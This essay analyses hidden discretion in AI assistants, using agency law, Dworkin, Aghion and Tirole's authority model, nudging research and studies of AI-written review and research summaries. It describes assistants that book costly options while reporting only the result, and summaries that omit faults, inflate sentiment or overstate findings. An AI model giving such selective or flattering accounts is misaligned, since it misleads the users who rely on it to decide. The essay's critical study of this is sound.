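# Hidden discretion in AI assistants that claim only to carry out the user's intent

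## What discretion means when acting on another's instructions

AI assistants are computer programs, most of them built on large language models, that act on requests written in ordinary language. Some only return text, such as a summary, a draft or a list of options. Others, called AI agents, also use tools to do things like search the web, run commands or pay for things. Ordinary requests rarely contain enough to act on, so somebody has to decide the rest. This makes it hard to defend the claim, often made by the people who build and sell these programs, that they are instruments that carry out what the user wanted and add nothing of their own. Lawyers, philosophers and economists wrote about the problem of incomplete instructions long before AI assistants existed, and their ideas apply fairly well here.

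The request "book me a hotel near the conference" specifies what to buy and roughly where. It doesn't specify a maximum price, how close counts as "near", whether the user would pay more for the right to cancel, or which booking sites to search, which limits the hotels the assistant can find. Suppose the assistant finds three rooms: one in the conference hotel at $310 a night, non-refundable; one ten minutes away on foot at $240, with free cancellation; and one twenty-five minutes away by tram at $150. Each is arguably near the conference. If the assistant books the $310 room for three nights and reports only that the hotel is booked, it has followed the instruction, but the user may never find out that the cheapest room would have cost $480 less.

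A request is underspecified when it omits or blurs information that the assistant needs to know what the user wants. Discretion is the freedom to choose among the courses of action that an instruction permits. It is hidden when nobody tells the user that there was a choice. The principal, a term used in both law and economics, is the person on whose behalf someone or something acts. Here, the principal is nearly always the user.

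### The sergeant's patrol

The word "discretion" has at least three meanings, which the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished in *The Model of Rules* (1967). The paper attacks the view, which Dworkin found in H. L. A. Hart and other legal positivists, that judges choose freely when no legal rule settles a case. Dworkin compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut because it exists only as a space inside a ring of restrictions, so it always makes sense to ask whose restrictions they are.

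Dworkin's best-known example is a sergeant whose lieutenant orders him to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The order sets a standard, experience, but the sergeant cannot apply it mechanically. He must decide, for example, whether ten quiet years in barracks count for more than two under fire. He has discretion in a weak sense because he must use judgment, and he can get the answer wrong. In a second weak sense, officials have discretion when they have the final say. A baseball umpire who rules on whether the ball or the runner reached second base first applies a definite standard, but has discretion because no other official will reverse the call. Dworkin kept the word "strong" for cases where the authority has set no standard on the point, as when the lieutenant tells the sergeant to pick any five men. Even then, others may call the sergeant's choice stupid or careless, but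 they cannot call it disobedient.

The hotel booking involves all three senses of discretion. "Near", like "most experienced", is a standard that needs judgment. A user who ends up on a tram every morning can fairly complain that the assistant misjudged it. A non-refundable payment puts the assistant close to the umpire's position, since reversing the decision now costs money. The request sets no standard for price, which looks like strong discretion. But the user's silence about price could mean "whatever you like" or "whatever I would have liked". Dworkin's argument about judges favours the second, stricter reading. He held that legal principles still bind a judge when the rules don't settle a case, so strong discretion is much rarer than the positivists supposed. Someone who says that an assistant only carries out the user's intent is making a parallel claim that the user's wishes still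 govern what the request leaves out, and the assistant merely has to judge what they are. That position is coherent, but it requires the assistant to have some evidence of those wishes, and a seven-word request from a stranger contains hardly any.

Law has a blunter distinction, between ministerial acts and discretionary ones. A ministerial act leaves the person who performs it nothing to choose; the US Supreme Court described ministerial duties in roughly those terms in *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867). A clerk who must record a deed once the form is complete and the fee has arrived performs a ministerial act. An official who decides whether an applicant is of good character does not. The label has consequences. Courts will order an official to perform a ministerial duty, but they are ordinarily unwilling to dictate how the official should use discretion. The common law also let a legal agent,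 meaning a person or firm with legal power to act for a principal, hand mechanical tasks to someone else without asking, though not the tasks for which the principal had relied on the legal agent's own judgment. (Ambiguous orders are a separate matter, and agency law has its own rules for them.)

In its strongest form, the claim that an assistant only executes requests means that its acts are ministerial. This is sometimes true. The request "Book the $240 room at this address for these three nights, at the refundable rate" leaves nothing important to choose. But a single errand usually involves both ministerial and discretionary acts. An assistant might use its discretion to pick a hotel, then perform the ministerial act of typing in the user's card number. A log that lists both as completed steps doesn't show which one involved discretion.

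### Choosing the options, and the order they come in

If the assistant returns a list instead of booking, the user makes the final choice, but much of the discretion may stay with the assistant. Choice architecture is the way options are selected, ordered, described and preset, and psychologists have studied for decades how much it affects what people pick. In the hotel example, the assistant could leave the tram hotel off the list (selection), put the conference hotel at the top (order), describe it as "$310, right at the venue" rather than "$160 a night more than the cheapest" (framing), or add "I'll book the first one unless you object" (a default).

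The most famous evidence concerns defaults. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed how its staff joined the 401(k), an employer-run retirement savings plan. Before April 1998, employees who wanted to save had to fill out a form or make a phone call, choose a contribution rate and pick their funds. From that date, the company enrolled new hires automatically unless they declined, and put 3% of their pay into a money market fund. They could change the rate or the fund at any time. Participation among new hires more than doubled, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*. More tellingly, a substantial fraction of participants stayed at exactly 3% in that fund, a combination very few earlier hires had picked when they had to choose for themselves. The default was not obviously a good choice, because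 once employees had a year's service, the company matched half of what they put in, up to 6% of pay, so anyone who stayed at 3% gave up half of the available match.

Madrian and Shea attribute the pattern partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice from the company. The advice explanation applies most easily to assistants. A traveller who sees one hotel preselected has some reason to think the assistant chose it because it suits her.

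Later work has found a smaller long-run effect. Choi, Laibson and colleagues, in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed nine 401(k) plans and accounted for the fact that people change jobs and often withdraw their balances when they do. They found that automatic enrolment raises steady-state saving by 0.6% of income. Earlier research had put the increase at 2.2%, as InvestmentNews reported in *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*. So a default can determine what people do at first without determining where they are ten years later, though for a hotel booking the initial choice is mostly what matters.

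Researchers still disagree about whether choice architecture in general has much effect. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) pooled more than 200 studies of "nudges", changes to choice architecture meant to steer people while leaving every option open. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43, which is small to medium by convention. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual outcomes. Nudges that changed the structure of the choice, including defaults, had larger effects than nudges that changed the information on offer or helped people keep to their intentions. Mertens and colleagues also found signs that small studies were more likely to be published if they were successful. In the uncorrected version, they calculated that the average would be 0.03 if this bias were severe,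 but they considered the evidence for severe bias only partial.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought the bias was severe. They reanalysed the same data with a method that combines many models of publication bias and gives most weight to those that predict the data best. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For nudges that supply information, the data favoured "no effect" by about 34 to 1. But the title slightly overstates the overall result. For all nudges together the odds were almost exactly even, so the data don't establish whether nudges work. For structural nudges the estimate was 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43, and Maier and colleagues called the question undecided. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the structural estimate rose to 0.23 and the odds moved to about 3 to 1 in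 favour of an effect.

The meaning of the near-zero average is still disputed. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published effects are positive, and that the correction assumes true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. If that average is near zero, the assumption implies that a great many harmful nudges went unpublished. They may exist, or perhaps most nudges do very little and a few do a lot. Both would leave the same pattern in print, and the data alone cannot distinguish them. Under the model that Maier and colleagues used, the nudges with a positive effect still average 0.26. An average over positive effects is bound to be positive, so this figure indicates how big the successes are but not how common they are.

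Wider surveys find similar results. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses, including some on incentives and training as well as nudges, and found an average effect size of 0.173 before correcting for publication bias and 0.063 after. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, notes that trials run by two government nudge units moved behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for trials published in academic journals.

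Reordering a list, then, may not let an assistant steer users wherever it likes. But the sceptics' own correction left the question open for defaults and the structure of a choice, the part of this literature that bears most directly on assistants. An assistant can also affect the outcome without any psychological effect on the user. She cannot pick a hotel that is missing from the list, and if the assistant books one outright, she does not make the choice at all.

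### The right to decide and control over the decision

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. They model the relationship between company bosses and their subordinates. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but bosses approve a great many proposals they have barely read.

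In the model, a principal and a subordinate face several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. For each of them, at least one project is so bad that they wouldn't choose blind. By putting in effort, the principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing; the subordinate does the same with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because it is better for her than a blind guess or doing nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The subordinate therefore determines the outcome with probability (1 − E)e.

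The same model applies with the user as the principal and the assistant as the subordinate. A busy user might have a 20% chance of knowing the hotel market well enough to choose (E = 0.2), while an assistant that searches quickly might have a 90% chance (e = 0.9). The user's own choice then prevails 20% of the time. The assistant's proposal prevails 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), even though the user can always overrule it. In the remaining 8% of cases, neither finds a hotel.

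Whether that is bad depends on a further number, α, which measures how far the two sides' interests agree. If the user's favourite hotel is worth B to her, the hotel that the assistant favours is worth αB on average. Leaving aside the effort of looking, she can expect

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

When α = 1, the assistant proposes exactly what she would have picked, and she gets 0.92B, compared with 0.2B if she had only her own research. Its control over the outcome does her no harm. At α = 0.5 she gets only 0.56B, but that is still far better than 0.2B, so it makes sense for her to keep approving the assistant's proposals, and her approval is therefore poor evidence that she got what she wanted.

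For a human subordinate, α falls below 1 because of perks, career prospects or a wish for less work. The same happens with an assistant whenever it ranks hotels differently than the user would, even if the assistant doesn't want anything. Its developer might earn a commission on some bookings or limit how many sites it searches to save money, or its training might have made it favor well-known chains.

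Checking is also more worthwhile when interests diverge. In the model, the principal's gain from a little more investigation is (1 − αe)B. With e = 0.9, this is 0.1B when interests agree fully (α = 1) and 0.55B when α = 0.5, which is five and a half times as much. Aghion and Tirole's principal knows α and adjusts how much she checks, but a user mostly has to guess it. A company that describes its assistant as purely an instrument of the user's wishes is in effect telling her that α is 1, and if she believes it, she will check very little.

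The subordinate may not give the principal much help with checking either. Aghion and Tirole asked when he gains by passing on information that would make her own investigation easier. He gains only if β, the share of his best payoff that he still gets when her favourite option is chosen, is greater than e. With e = 0.9, he does better to keep quiet unless her favourite gives him more than 90% of what his own would. With an AI assistant, the company that designs it has this incentive, which would show up in ordinary design choices, such as whether the user can open the full list of search results.

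The right to overrule is worth even less when reversing a decision costs money. Aghion and Tirole treat this case as a halfway form of delegation, in which the subordinate goes ahead without approval and the principal can pay to stop the project afterwards. She does so only when the loss from letting it continue is larger than the cost of stopping it. If cancelling the $310 room costs $200, a user who would have been $150 better off elsewhere is right to keep it, so she bears the $150 loss even though she had the power to reverse the choice.

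### When interpretation becomes decision

Every reading of a request involves some judgment, and it would be silly to call all of it decision-making on the user's behalf. Three questions help to tell where one shades into the other:

1. Did the request permit materially different outcomes?
2. Who chose among them, and on what basis?
3. Could the user see the choice and reverse it?

"Materially" different has to mean different in a way this user would care about. Most people would want to be told about a choice between a $310 room and a $150 room, but not about a choice between identical rooms on the third and fourth floors at the same price.

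Whether an assistant is interpreting an instruction or making its own decision depends mostly on the basis for its choice. If it picks the $240 room because the user's last four bookings were all refundable and within walking distance, its reasons come from the user, and the choice can fairly be called interpretation. If it picks the $310 room because that hotel came first on the only site it searched, the user's wishes played no part. The booking alone doesn't show which kind of choice the assistant made. An assistant that goes by what most travellers prefer falls between these cases, because its choice is a reasonable guess about a stranger but may be quite wrong about this user.

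A user can also see the result without seeing the choice behind it. "Booked: conference hotel, $310 a night, non-refundable" is an accurate and complete receipt, but it doesn't show that a room was available for less than half the price. Disclosure has limits too. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reviews evidence that telling people about a nudge does not make them less susceptible to it, although their susceptibility depends a good deal on whether they already wanted the option. And if a user learns of a choice only after it has become expensive to change, she can do little with the information.

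A serious objection to this worry is that a good assistant is supposed to fill gaps. Someone who asks a secretary to book a hotel and gets back eight questions about tram lines and cancellation terms will soon stop delegating the task, because each question returns some of the work they were trying to hand over. Fuller instructions would not remove the need for judgment either. Writing about law in *Discretion and Rules*, Schneider (1992) observed that broadly applicable rules are bound to be incomplete and ambiguous and to fail in some cases, and that giving discretion to the people who apply them can soften those drawbacks, at the risk that they abuse it. There is also no neutral default. Some hotel has to come first on the list, and the company in Madrian and Shea's study already had a default before 1998, under which new employees saved nothing.

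Aghion and Tirole's model partly supports this view. It shows how much a busy user gains from an assistant whose interests are close to hers. It also shows a drawback of too much supervision, since a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him investigates less. This drawback applies less well to AI assistants. A program doesn't search less thoroughly because the user rejected its last suggestion, though a developer who expects users to redo every search by hand might spend less on making the search good.

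The argument defends filling gaps in a request, which an assistant can do openly. For example, it can write, "I took the refundable room at $240; there was one at $150, twenty-five minutes out by tram." The user can read this in a few seconds and doesn't have to reply. Deciding when to stop and ask is harder and depends on the stakes. A single booking also involves dozens of small choices, and a message that listed them all would go unread. The assistant has to leave most of them out, and because the request doesn't specify which ones the user would want to hear about, the assistant has to decide that too.

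## How agency law treats ambiguous orders, from an 1872 sugar dispute

Long before AI assistants existed, merchants sent loosely worded orders to people who acted for them. When a deal went wrong, courts had to decide who should pay for the misunderstanding. The leading English case is *Ireland v Livingston*, an 1872 House of Lords decision about a cargo of sugar. Later judges have limited it, largely because it is now so easy to ask what an order means.

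### Five hundred tons, more or less

Joseph Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, wrote to ask George Ireland's firm in Mauritius to buy and ship sugar for him. The firm was legally his agent and worked on commission. Livingston set a maximum price covering cost, freight and insurance. He asked for 500 tons, but said that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped the firm get a suitable ship. The firm could not find that much sugar at his price, so it bought and shipped about 400 tons.

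Livingston refused the 400-ton cargo because, as he read his own letter, he had ordered a single shipload of between 450 and 550 tons. The firm thought the letter allowed it to buy whatever sugar was available within his price, up to about 500 tons, and to send it in more than one shipment if necessary. On that reading, the 50-ton allowance made it easier to fill a ship and did not rule out a smaller load.

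The firm sued. The Exchequer Chamber, an appeal court of the time, sided with Livingston. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard argument in June 1871, took the opinions of four judges from the lower courts, and found for the firm on 30 April 1872. Lord Chelmsford reasoned that someone who gives an order with two possible meanings cannot disown a legal agent who honestly acts on one of them, merely because he had the other in mind. Livingston could have written a clearer letter, so the misunderstanding was his own fault. The Lords did not need to hold that the firm's reading was better than his, only that it was a fair one. (That two courts took the same sentence in opposite ways is decent evidence that it really was ambiguous.)

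Bowstead's *A Digest of the Law of Agency* (1896) turned the decision into a general rule. If an order is "fairly capable" of more than one meaning, anything the legal agent does in good faith within one of those meanings counts as authorized, even if the principal intended another. Two older cases in the same book show why "fairly" matters. In an 1851 case, a legal agent was told to sell goods at a price that would bring in 15 shillings a ton, net cash, and sold them at 15s. 6d. with two months to pay. The court upheld the sale because the instruction could fairly mean a price that left 15 shillings after allowing for interest. In an 1830 case, a legal agent had undertaken to sell stock when the funds, meaning British government debt, stood at 85 "or over". The court held that he had to sell at 85 and could not wait for a better price.

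When an order is general rather than ambiguous, courts assume that the principal wanted the job done in the usual way. A stockbroker with authority to sell shares may not sell them on credit, for example, because brokers don't usually do that. But Bowstead also describes a custom at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, where brokers and underwriters treated setting off their debts to each other as payment. A client who had told his broker to collect the money due on a policy was bound by this custom only if he knew of it, because the courts thought it unreasonable. AI assistants also have trade customs that most users have never heard of, such as searching only the sites that a developer has made arrangements with.

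A fair reading can also protect outsiders who deal with the legal agent. In the High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), a New York paper manufacturer had told its Sydney representatives in writing to submit all contracts to it "for approval". The judges held that this could reasonably mean the Sydney firm was free to make provisional contracts that would bind the manufacturer unless it objected. A jury could then take the manufacturer's silence as consent. An assistant that writes "I'll book the first one unless you object" relies on much the same idea, but a user who hasn't opened the message hasn't clearly agreed to anything.

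### When the legal agent could have asked

The best-known limit on the sugar rule comes from *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), a Court of Appeal case about a sale of cloves. Singapore sellers had sold the cloves to Indian buyers under a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. The buyers heard that the ship and its cargo were lost, and persuaded an Indian court to forbid payment. European Asian Bank then sued in England for the money.

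One of the judges, Robert Goff, accepted that a legal agent will normally expect to act on his instructions "without more". But where the ambiguity is "patent on the face of the document", he thought it may well be right to ask the principal to clear it up first, if time permits, "especially with the facilities of modern communications available to him". Lord Leggatt quoted this cautious wording forty years later when he restated the law in the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). A legal agent who honestly and reasonably takes an instruction in a particular sense does not break the contract by acting on it, but it must also have been reasonable to rely on that understanding without asking.

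Who could most easily have prevented the mistake depends partly on how quickly the parties could communicate. Mauritius had no telegraph cable until the 1890s, so a question to Liverpool would have gone by sea and taken weeks each way, while sugar prices moved. Livingston could have avoided the dispute by adding one sentence to his letter. When the person reading an unclear order can telephone the person who wrote it, it is much less obvious that the writer should bear the loss. Better drafting won't remove the problem. *Unclear or Ambiguous Instructions in the World of Documentary Credits* points out that the banks' own rules required "complete and precise" instructions for letters of credit, and that ambiguous ones turned up anyway.

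Shipmasters lost discretion in the same way. According to Bowstead, the master of a British ship could, without orders, borrow on the owners' credit, pledge the cargo as security for a loan, and in an extreme case sell the ship. He had these powers only when he could not, in practice, reach the owners. Lawyers call the wider doctrine agency of necessity, and *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity* examines how it applies in an age of mobile phones and email. The article also notes that the other party to the deal may not know what the supposed legal agent did to get instructions, and cannot safely take his word that he has authority.

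Even when an agent can telephone to ask what an order means, people disagree about when the agent should. In a case from the 1920s, a customer of Westminster Bank sent a telegram to stop a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal thought the bank should have noticed that something was wrong and asked him. The House of Lords accepted that banks owe a duty of care in such cases but decided that this bank had not breached it.

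The law treats clear instructions differently. Fraudsters deceived Fiona Philipp, the claimant in the 2023 case, into sending £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays telephoned her before each of the two payments, and she confirmed both. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to second-guess her, because a bank must promptly carry out a clear and valid payment instruction, however unwise the payment. In English law, the bank's duty to use reasonable care and skill arises where the customer's instruction leaves it some discretion, such as a choice between methods of transfer.

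By Goff's standard, an assistant in a live conversation has almost none of the Mauritius firm's excuse for not asking, because the user is right there. An AI agent that works overnight has a little more, though it can often hold a room until morning without paying. Even when a question is easy to send, the user still has to answer it. Goff was also writing about ambiguity that any reader could see, such as the vagueness of "near the conference". The earlier hotel request never mentions price, so it doesn't look ambiguous about price, and an assistant has to know something about travellers to notice the gap.

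### What the legal agent reasonably believes

American law emphasizes the legal agent's beliefs. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is the American Law Institute's summary of US case law, which judges often follow but don't have to. Section 2.02 defines the scope of actual authority, meaning what the principal has really authorized rather than what outsiders may suppose. It covers the acts that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and any others necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. This scope depends on how the legal agent reasonably understands those words and objectives when deciding how to act.

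The same section explains what makes an understanding reasonable. If the legal agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning governs, even if the wording is odd. If the Mauritius firm had known that Livingston always meant a single full shipload, it could not have relied on the ambiguity of his letter. It would probably have lost in England too, because it would not have acted in good faith. If the legal agent doesn't know what the principal means, the test is how a reasonable person in the same position would interpret the words, given the context and the legal agent's duty of loyalty.

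The reference to loyalty matters most for discretion. Suppose the user had asked a human legal agent to book her hotel, and only the conference hotel paid him a commission. The $310 room fits "near the conference", but he has to interpret the phrase as someone loyal to her would, so his commission cannot count as a reason for choosing that room. The *Restatement* separately requires a legal agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit, and he may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the work unless the principal consents. He must also make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that he knows or should know, if they are material to his duties or he has reason to know that the principal would want them.

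That last duty is about the closest agency law comes to forbidding hidden discretion, but the legal agent must still judge which facts this principal would care about.

### Passing the choice to someone else

A principal who leaves room for judgment has usually chosen who will exercise it. The maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* means that someone with delegated power cannot delegate it again. Bowstead traces it to the confidential character of the relationship, so it applies to work that involves discretion or personal trust, and not to purely ministerial acts. In one case, four liquidators winding up a company wanted one of them to accept bills of exchange (written orders to pay) for all four. They could not give him a general power to do so, because deciding which bills to accept took discretion, but they could tell him to accept one particular bill. In another, a shipmaster with authority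 to sell some goods couldn't find a buyer, but he still had no implied right to send them on for somebody else to sell.

A legal agent may use a substitute without the principal's express permission if trade custom allows it, if an unforeseen emergency requires it, or if the principal knew from the start that a substitute would do the work. The principal is not bound by what the substitute does unless the delegation was permitted in some way. Even then, the principal ordinarily has no contract with the substitute and can claim only against the original legal agent.

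In a case from the 1870s, a shipowner engaged a legal agent in China to sell a ship for no less than a set price. With the owner's consent, the agent passed the job to a second man, who failed to find a buyer, bought the ship himself at the minimum price and resold it at a large profit. Although he had kept to the minimum price, the only figure in his instructions, the court held that he was answerable directly to the owner and had to hand over the profit. Bowstead admitted that the owner's direct claim was hard to reconcile with other decisions.

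AI assistants routinely pass work to search engines, booking sites and sometimes other models. Under the old rule, an assistant could let anyone competent process a card payment, but it would need the user's consent or an established custom to leave the choice of hotel to a booking site's ranking. Custom might well permit this, since so much software works this way, but the user would still have trouble finding out whose ranking was used to choose the hotel.

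### A broker's line between execution and decision

Most of these rules depend on what was reasonable, which a court decides afterwards. American securities regulation sets a much clearer boundary in *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, a rule from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces conduct rules for US brokerage firms.

Under this rule, a broker may use discretion in a customer's account only after the customer has given written authority to a named individual and the firm has accepted the account in writing. The firm must then promptly approve each discretionary order in writing, and review the account often enough to catch trading that is excessive for the customer's means. But the broker needs no such authority to choose the time or price of an order for "a definite amount of a specified security". If a customer says "buy 100 shares of this company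 today, at whatever price looks good", the broker has to use some judgment, but under the rule this is part of carrying out the order. If she says "put $10,000 into something safe", the broker would be choosing the security, which requires the paperwork.

A customer can give a broker discretion over time and price without putting it in writing, but that discretion normally ends with the business day on which she gave it, unless she signs and dates a written instruction to the contrary. Some institutional orders have a separate exception. The broker must also record any use of the discretion on the order ticket.

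The brokerage rule would be hard to adapt for assistants. Under a similar rule, "Book the Harbour Hotel for these three nights at the best rate you can find today" would be an execution, and "book me a hotel near the conference" would need broader permission, given in advance. One share of a company's common stock is the same as any other, so once the customer has fixed the security and the amount, little remains to settle except time and price. Hotel rooms vary in cancellation terms, noise and much else, and requiring users to specify all of this would be like making them fill out a form for nearly every errand. The brokerage rule also works because FINRA can hold a firm and a named person to it.

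### Who would owe these duties?

Noam Kolt applies agency law and the economics of delegation to AI in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). Kolt argues that both help to identify what can go wrong: the AI agent may have information that the user lacks, the limits of its authority may be unclear, and it may not act in the user's interest. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and legal enforcement, but Kolt doubts that they will work well on systems that act very fast, at large scale and for reasons that people can't readily interpret. Unlike a human salesman, a program also has no salary to lose and no assets for a court to seize.

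The duty to disclose is also hard to apply. *Towards Agentic AI Governance (2026)*, a review of proposals for governing AI agents, summarizes Kolt's point that it is hard to establish what such a system knows or ought to know. Suppose the $150 hotel appeared on the second page of search results, and the harness, the software that supplies the model's context and runs its tools, passed on only the first page. The model never received the information, but the company that built the harness could have made sure it did. Good logs would show what happened, but not whether anyone had a duty to check the second page.

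The same review objects that work of this kind relies heavily on the common law and leaves out civil law, international law, and religious and customary systems. That is a fair criticism of its reach, since much of the world doesn't use these doctrines, but it weakens the underlying ideas less. Section 665 of the German Civil Code, for example, lets a person acting on another's instructions depart from them if he may assume that the other would approve if he knew the facts. He must first give notice and wait for a decision, unless delay would be dangerous. Goff reached a similar position from English cases.

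A more basic obstacle is that agency law is about persons. Under the *Restatement* definition that Kolt quotes, one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents to do so. A program cannot consent in that sense. A comment in the *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and a court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* likewise ruled that an AI agent is a tool. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* reports one proposal to amend agency law so that programs count as agents. That might settle whether a contract binds the user, but a program found disloyal would still have no money to pay damages, so some person or company would have to be responsible for paying them.

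The developer is the obvious candidate. It trains the model and decides what the harness passes on, and it may earn a commission on bookings. If it advertises a service that acts on the user's behalf, it has arguably consented to act for her. A disclaimer in its terms of service would not necessarily defeat that argument, because courts look at the substance of a relationship as well as its label. Control is harder to establish. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* describes a proposal that would identify the principal by asking who is involved in the program's actions, supervises them and can directly control them. That is the user for the wording of a request, but it may well be the developer for the order in which hotels appear. The developer would then be the principal for that part of the errand, rather than someone who owes duties to the user.

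If the assistant is only a tool, its booking counts as the user's own act, so she may be bound by its reading of her request, as Livingston was by the firm's reading of his letter. But Livingston could have demanded that the firm account for any secret profit on his sugar, while she has to look for similar protection in the developer's terms or in consumer law.

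## Summaries that decide what the user gets to weigh

A user who asks an assistant to summarize some reviews probably doesn't want to read the originals, so she decides based on what the assistant passes on. Like a legal agent who must report material facts, the assistant has to judge which facts matter to her.

### Ten reviews and two accurate summaries

Suppose a user is considering a pair of $80 headphones and asks an assistant to summarize the ten reviews on a shop's website. The average rating is 4 out of 5. Eight reviewers praise the sound, five the fit and two the battery. Three report that the left earpiece stopped working within three months. One of those three adds that the shop refused a refund. Another reviewer complains that the parcel came late.

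The assistant could write an upbeat summary:

> Buyers rate these headphones 4 out of 5. They praise the clear sound, comfortable fit and long battery life. A few mention problems with one earpiece.

Or it could write a cautious one:

> Three of ten reviewers say the left earpiece stopped working within three months, and one of them could not get a refund. Others like the sound and the fit.

Everything in both summaries is true, but a shopper will probably buy the headphones after reading the upbeat one and keep looking after reading the cautious one.

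The assistant first chose what to keep. Both versions leave out the late parcel. The upbeat one also drops the refusal of a refund and the three-month limit, while the cautious one drops the average rating and the battery. Then it chose the order, putting the fault last in one version and first in the other. It also decided how much weight to give a minority. The upbeat version presents two people's praise for the battery alongside eight people's praise for the sound, as if they were equally common, and describes the three people with broken headphones as "a few". Finally, it chose the wording. "Problems with one earpiece" could mean an occasional crackle, which "stopped working" rules out. Order and wording are tools of choice architecture, as is the way a shop arranges its shelves.

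A fact-checker who compared each sentence with the reviews would pass both summaries, because that kind of check can catch false statements but not omissions, or true statements so vague that the reader draws the wrong conclusion. Whether a summary is fair depends on what the reader wants to do with it. The upbeat version is good enough for someone who wants headphones for one long flight next week. But it leaves out the fact most likely to change the mind of someone buying a present that should last for years, and gives her no reason to look for it.

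### What happens when machines summarize reviews

The most recent evidence from a real service is *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026), which compared TripAdvisor's AI-written summaries of 905 hotels in 21 American cities with 96,630 customer reviews of the same hotels. The study scored both with VADER, a program that rates a text's sentiment from −1 to +1 based on its word choice. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71, a very large difference by the usual convention (Cohen's d = 1.30). The gap was widest for hotels with around 2.5 to 3 stars and those with few reviews, and it shrank towards zero near five stars. The summaries therefore made bad hotels look more like good ones than the reviews did.

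Some of this gap may come from Quan and Shen's method, which compares the score of one summary with the average score of many reviews. Suppose that 85% of a hotel's reviews score 0.95 and the rest score −0.65. The average is 0.71, but a summary that describes the typical stay and adds a mild caveat could easily score above 0.9. Quan and Shen suggest that training for helpfulness and engagement makes models too cheerful. That may be true, but a model could also produce similar scores by reporting the majority view and shrinking the minority view to a clause. Either way, a guest who would have been among the unhappy 15% is badly served. Quan and Shen did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's choice of hotel.

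In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) tested people's choices. They first had several language models summarize Amazon reviews of electronics and interviews from CNN and NPR, then had GPT-4o-mini label each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases. In 10.12%, the summary resembled the opening third of the text noticeably more than the middle third, which matters when a reviewer starts with praise and mentions the fault later.

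For the purchase test, Alessa and colleagues picked summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Seventy people read either these summaries or the original reviews, for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. The researchers told their peer reviewers that participants chose the product about 84% of the time after reading a summary and about 52% of the time after reading an original. Summary readers would also pay 4.5% more.

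This is a big effect, but it applies to a small share of summaries. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that for four of the models, only about 4% of summaries of Amazon reviews turned a neutral or negative review positive. The models toned down praise more often. Three of them turned a positive review neutral 6% to 7% of the time, and the fourth did so 21% of the time. The purchase test also compared distorted summaries with full reviews rather than with faithful summaries, so part of the difference could come from reading something shorter.

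The press coverage left out most of these qualifications, which shows that people also write summaries that sound accurate but claim too much. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* opens by saying that customers are 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary. The difference is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms, and the article mentions only further down that the researchers deliberately chose extreme cases.

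### Broader claims than the research supports

Language models seem to broaden a study's conclusions more than experts do when summarizing it, at least in medical research. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of abstracts and articles from leading journals. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: dropping the limits on whom it covers, changing it from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

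One abstract in their sample reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo at either of two weekly doses over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It did not affect their body mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in such patients. A doctor who read only the summary would not learn that the result covered just 26 weeks.

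Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). When an outcome is common, an odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of the proportions. In a separate set of medical abstracts, for example, 20% of the originals and 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained a broad conclusion, which is a little over three times the proportion but more than seven times the odds.

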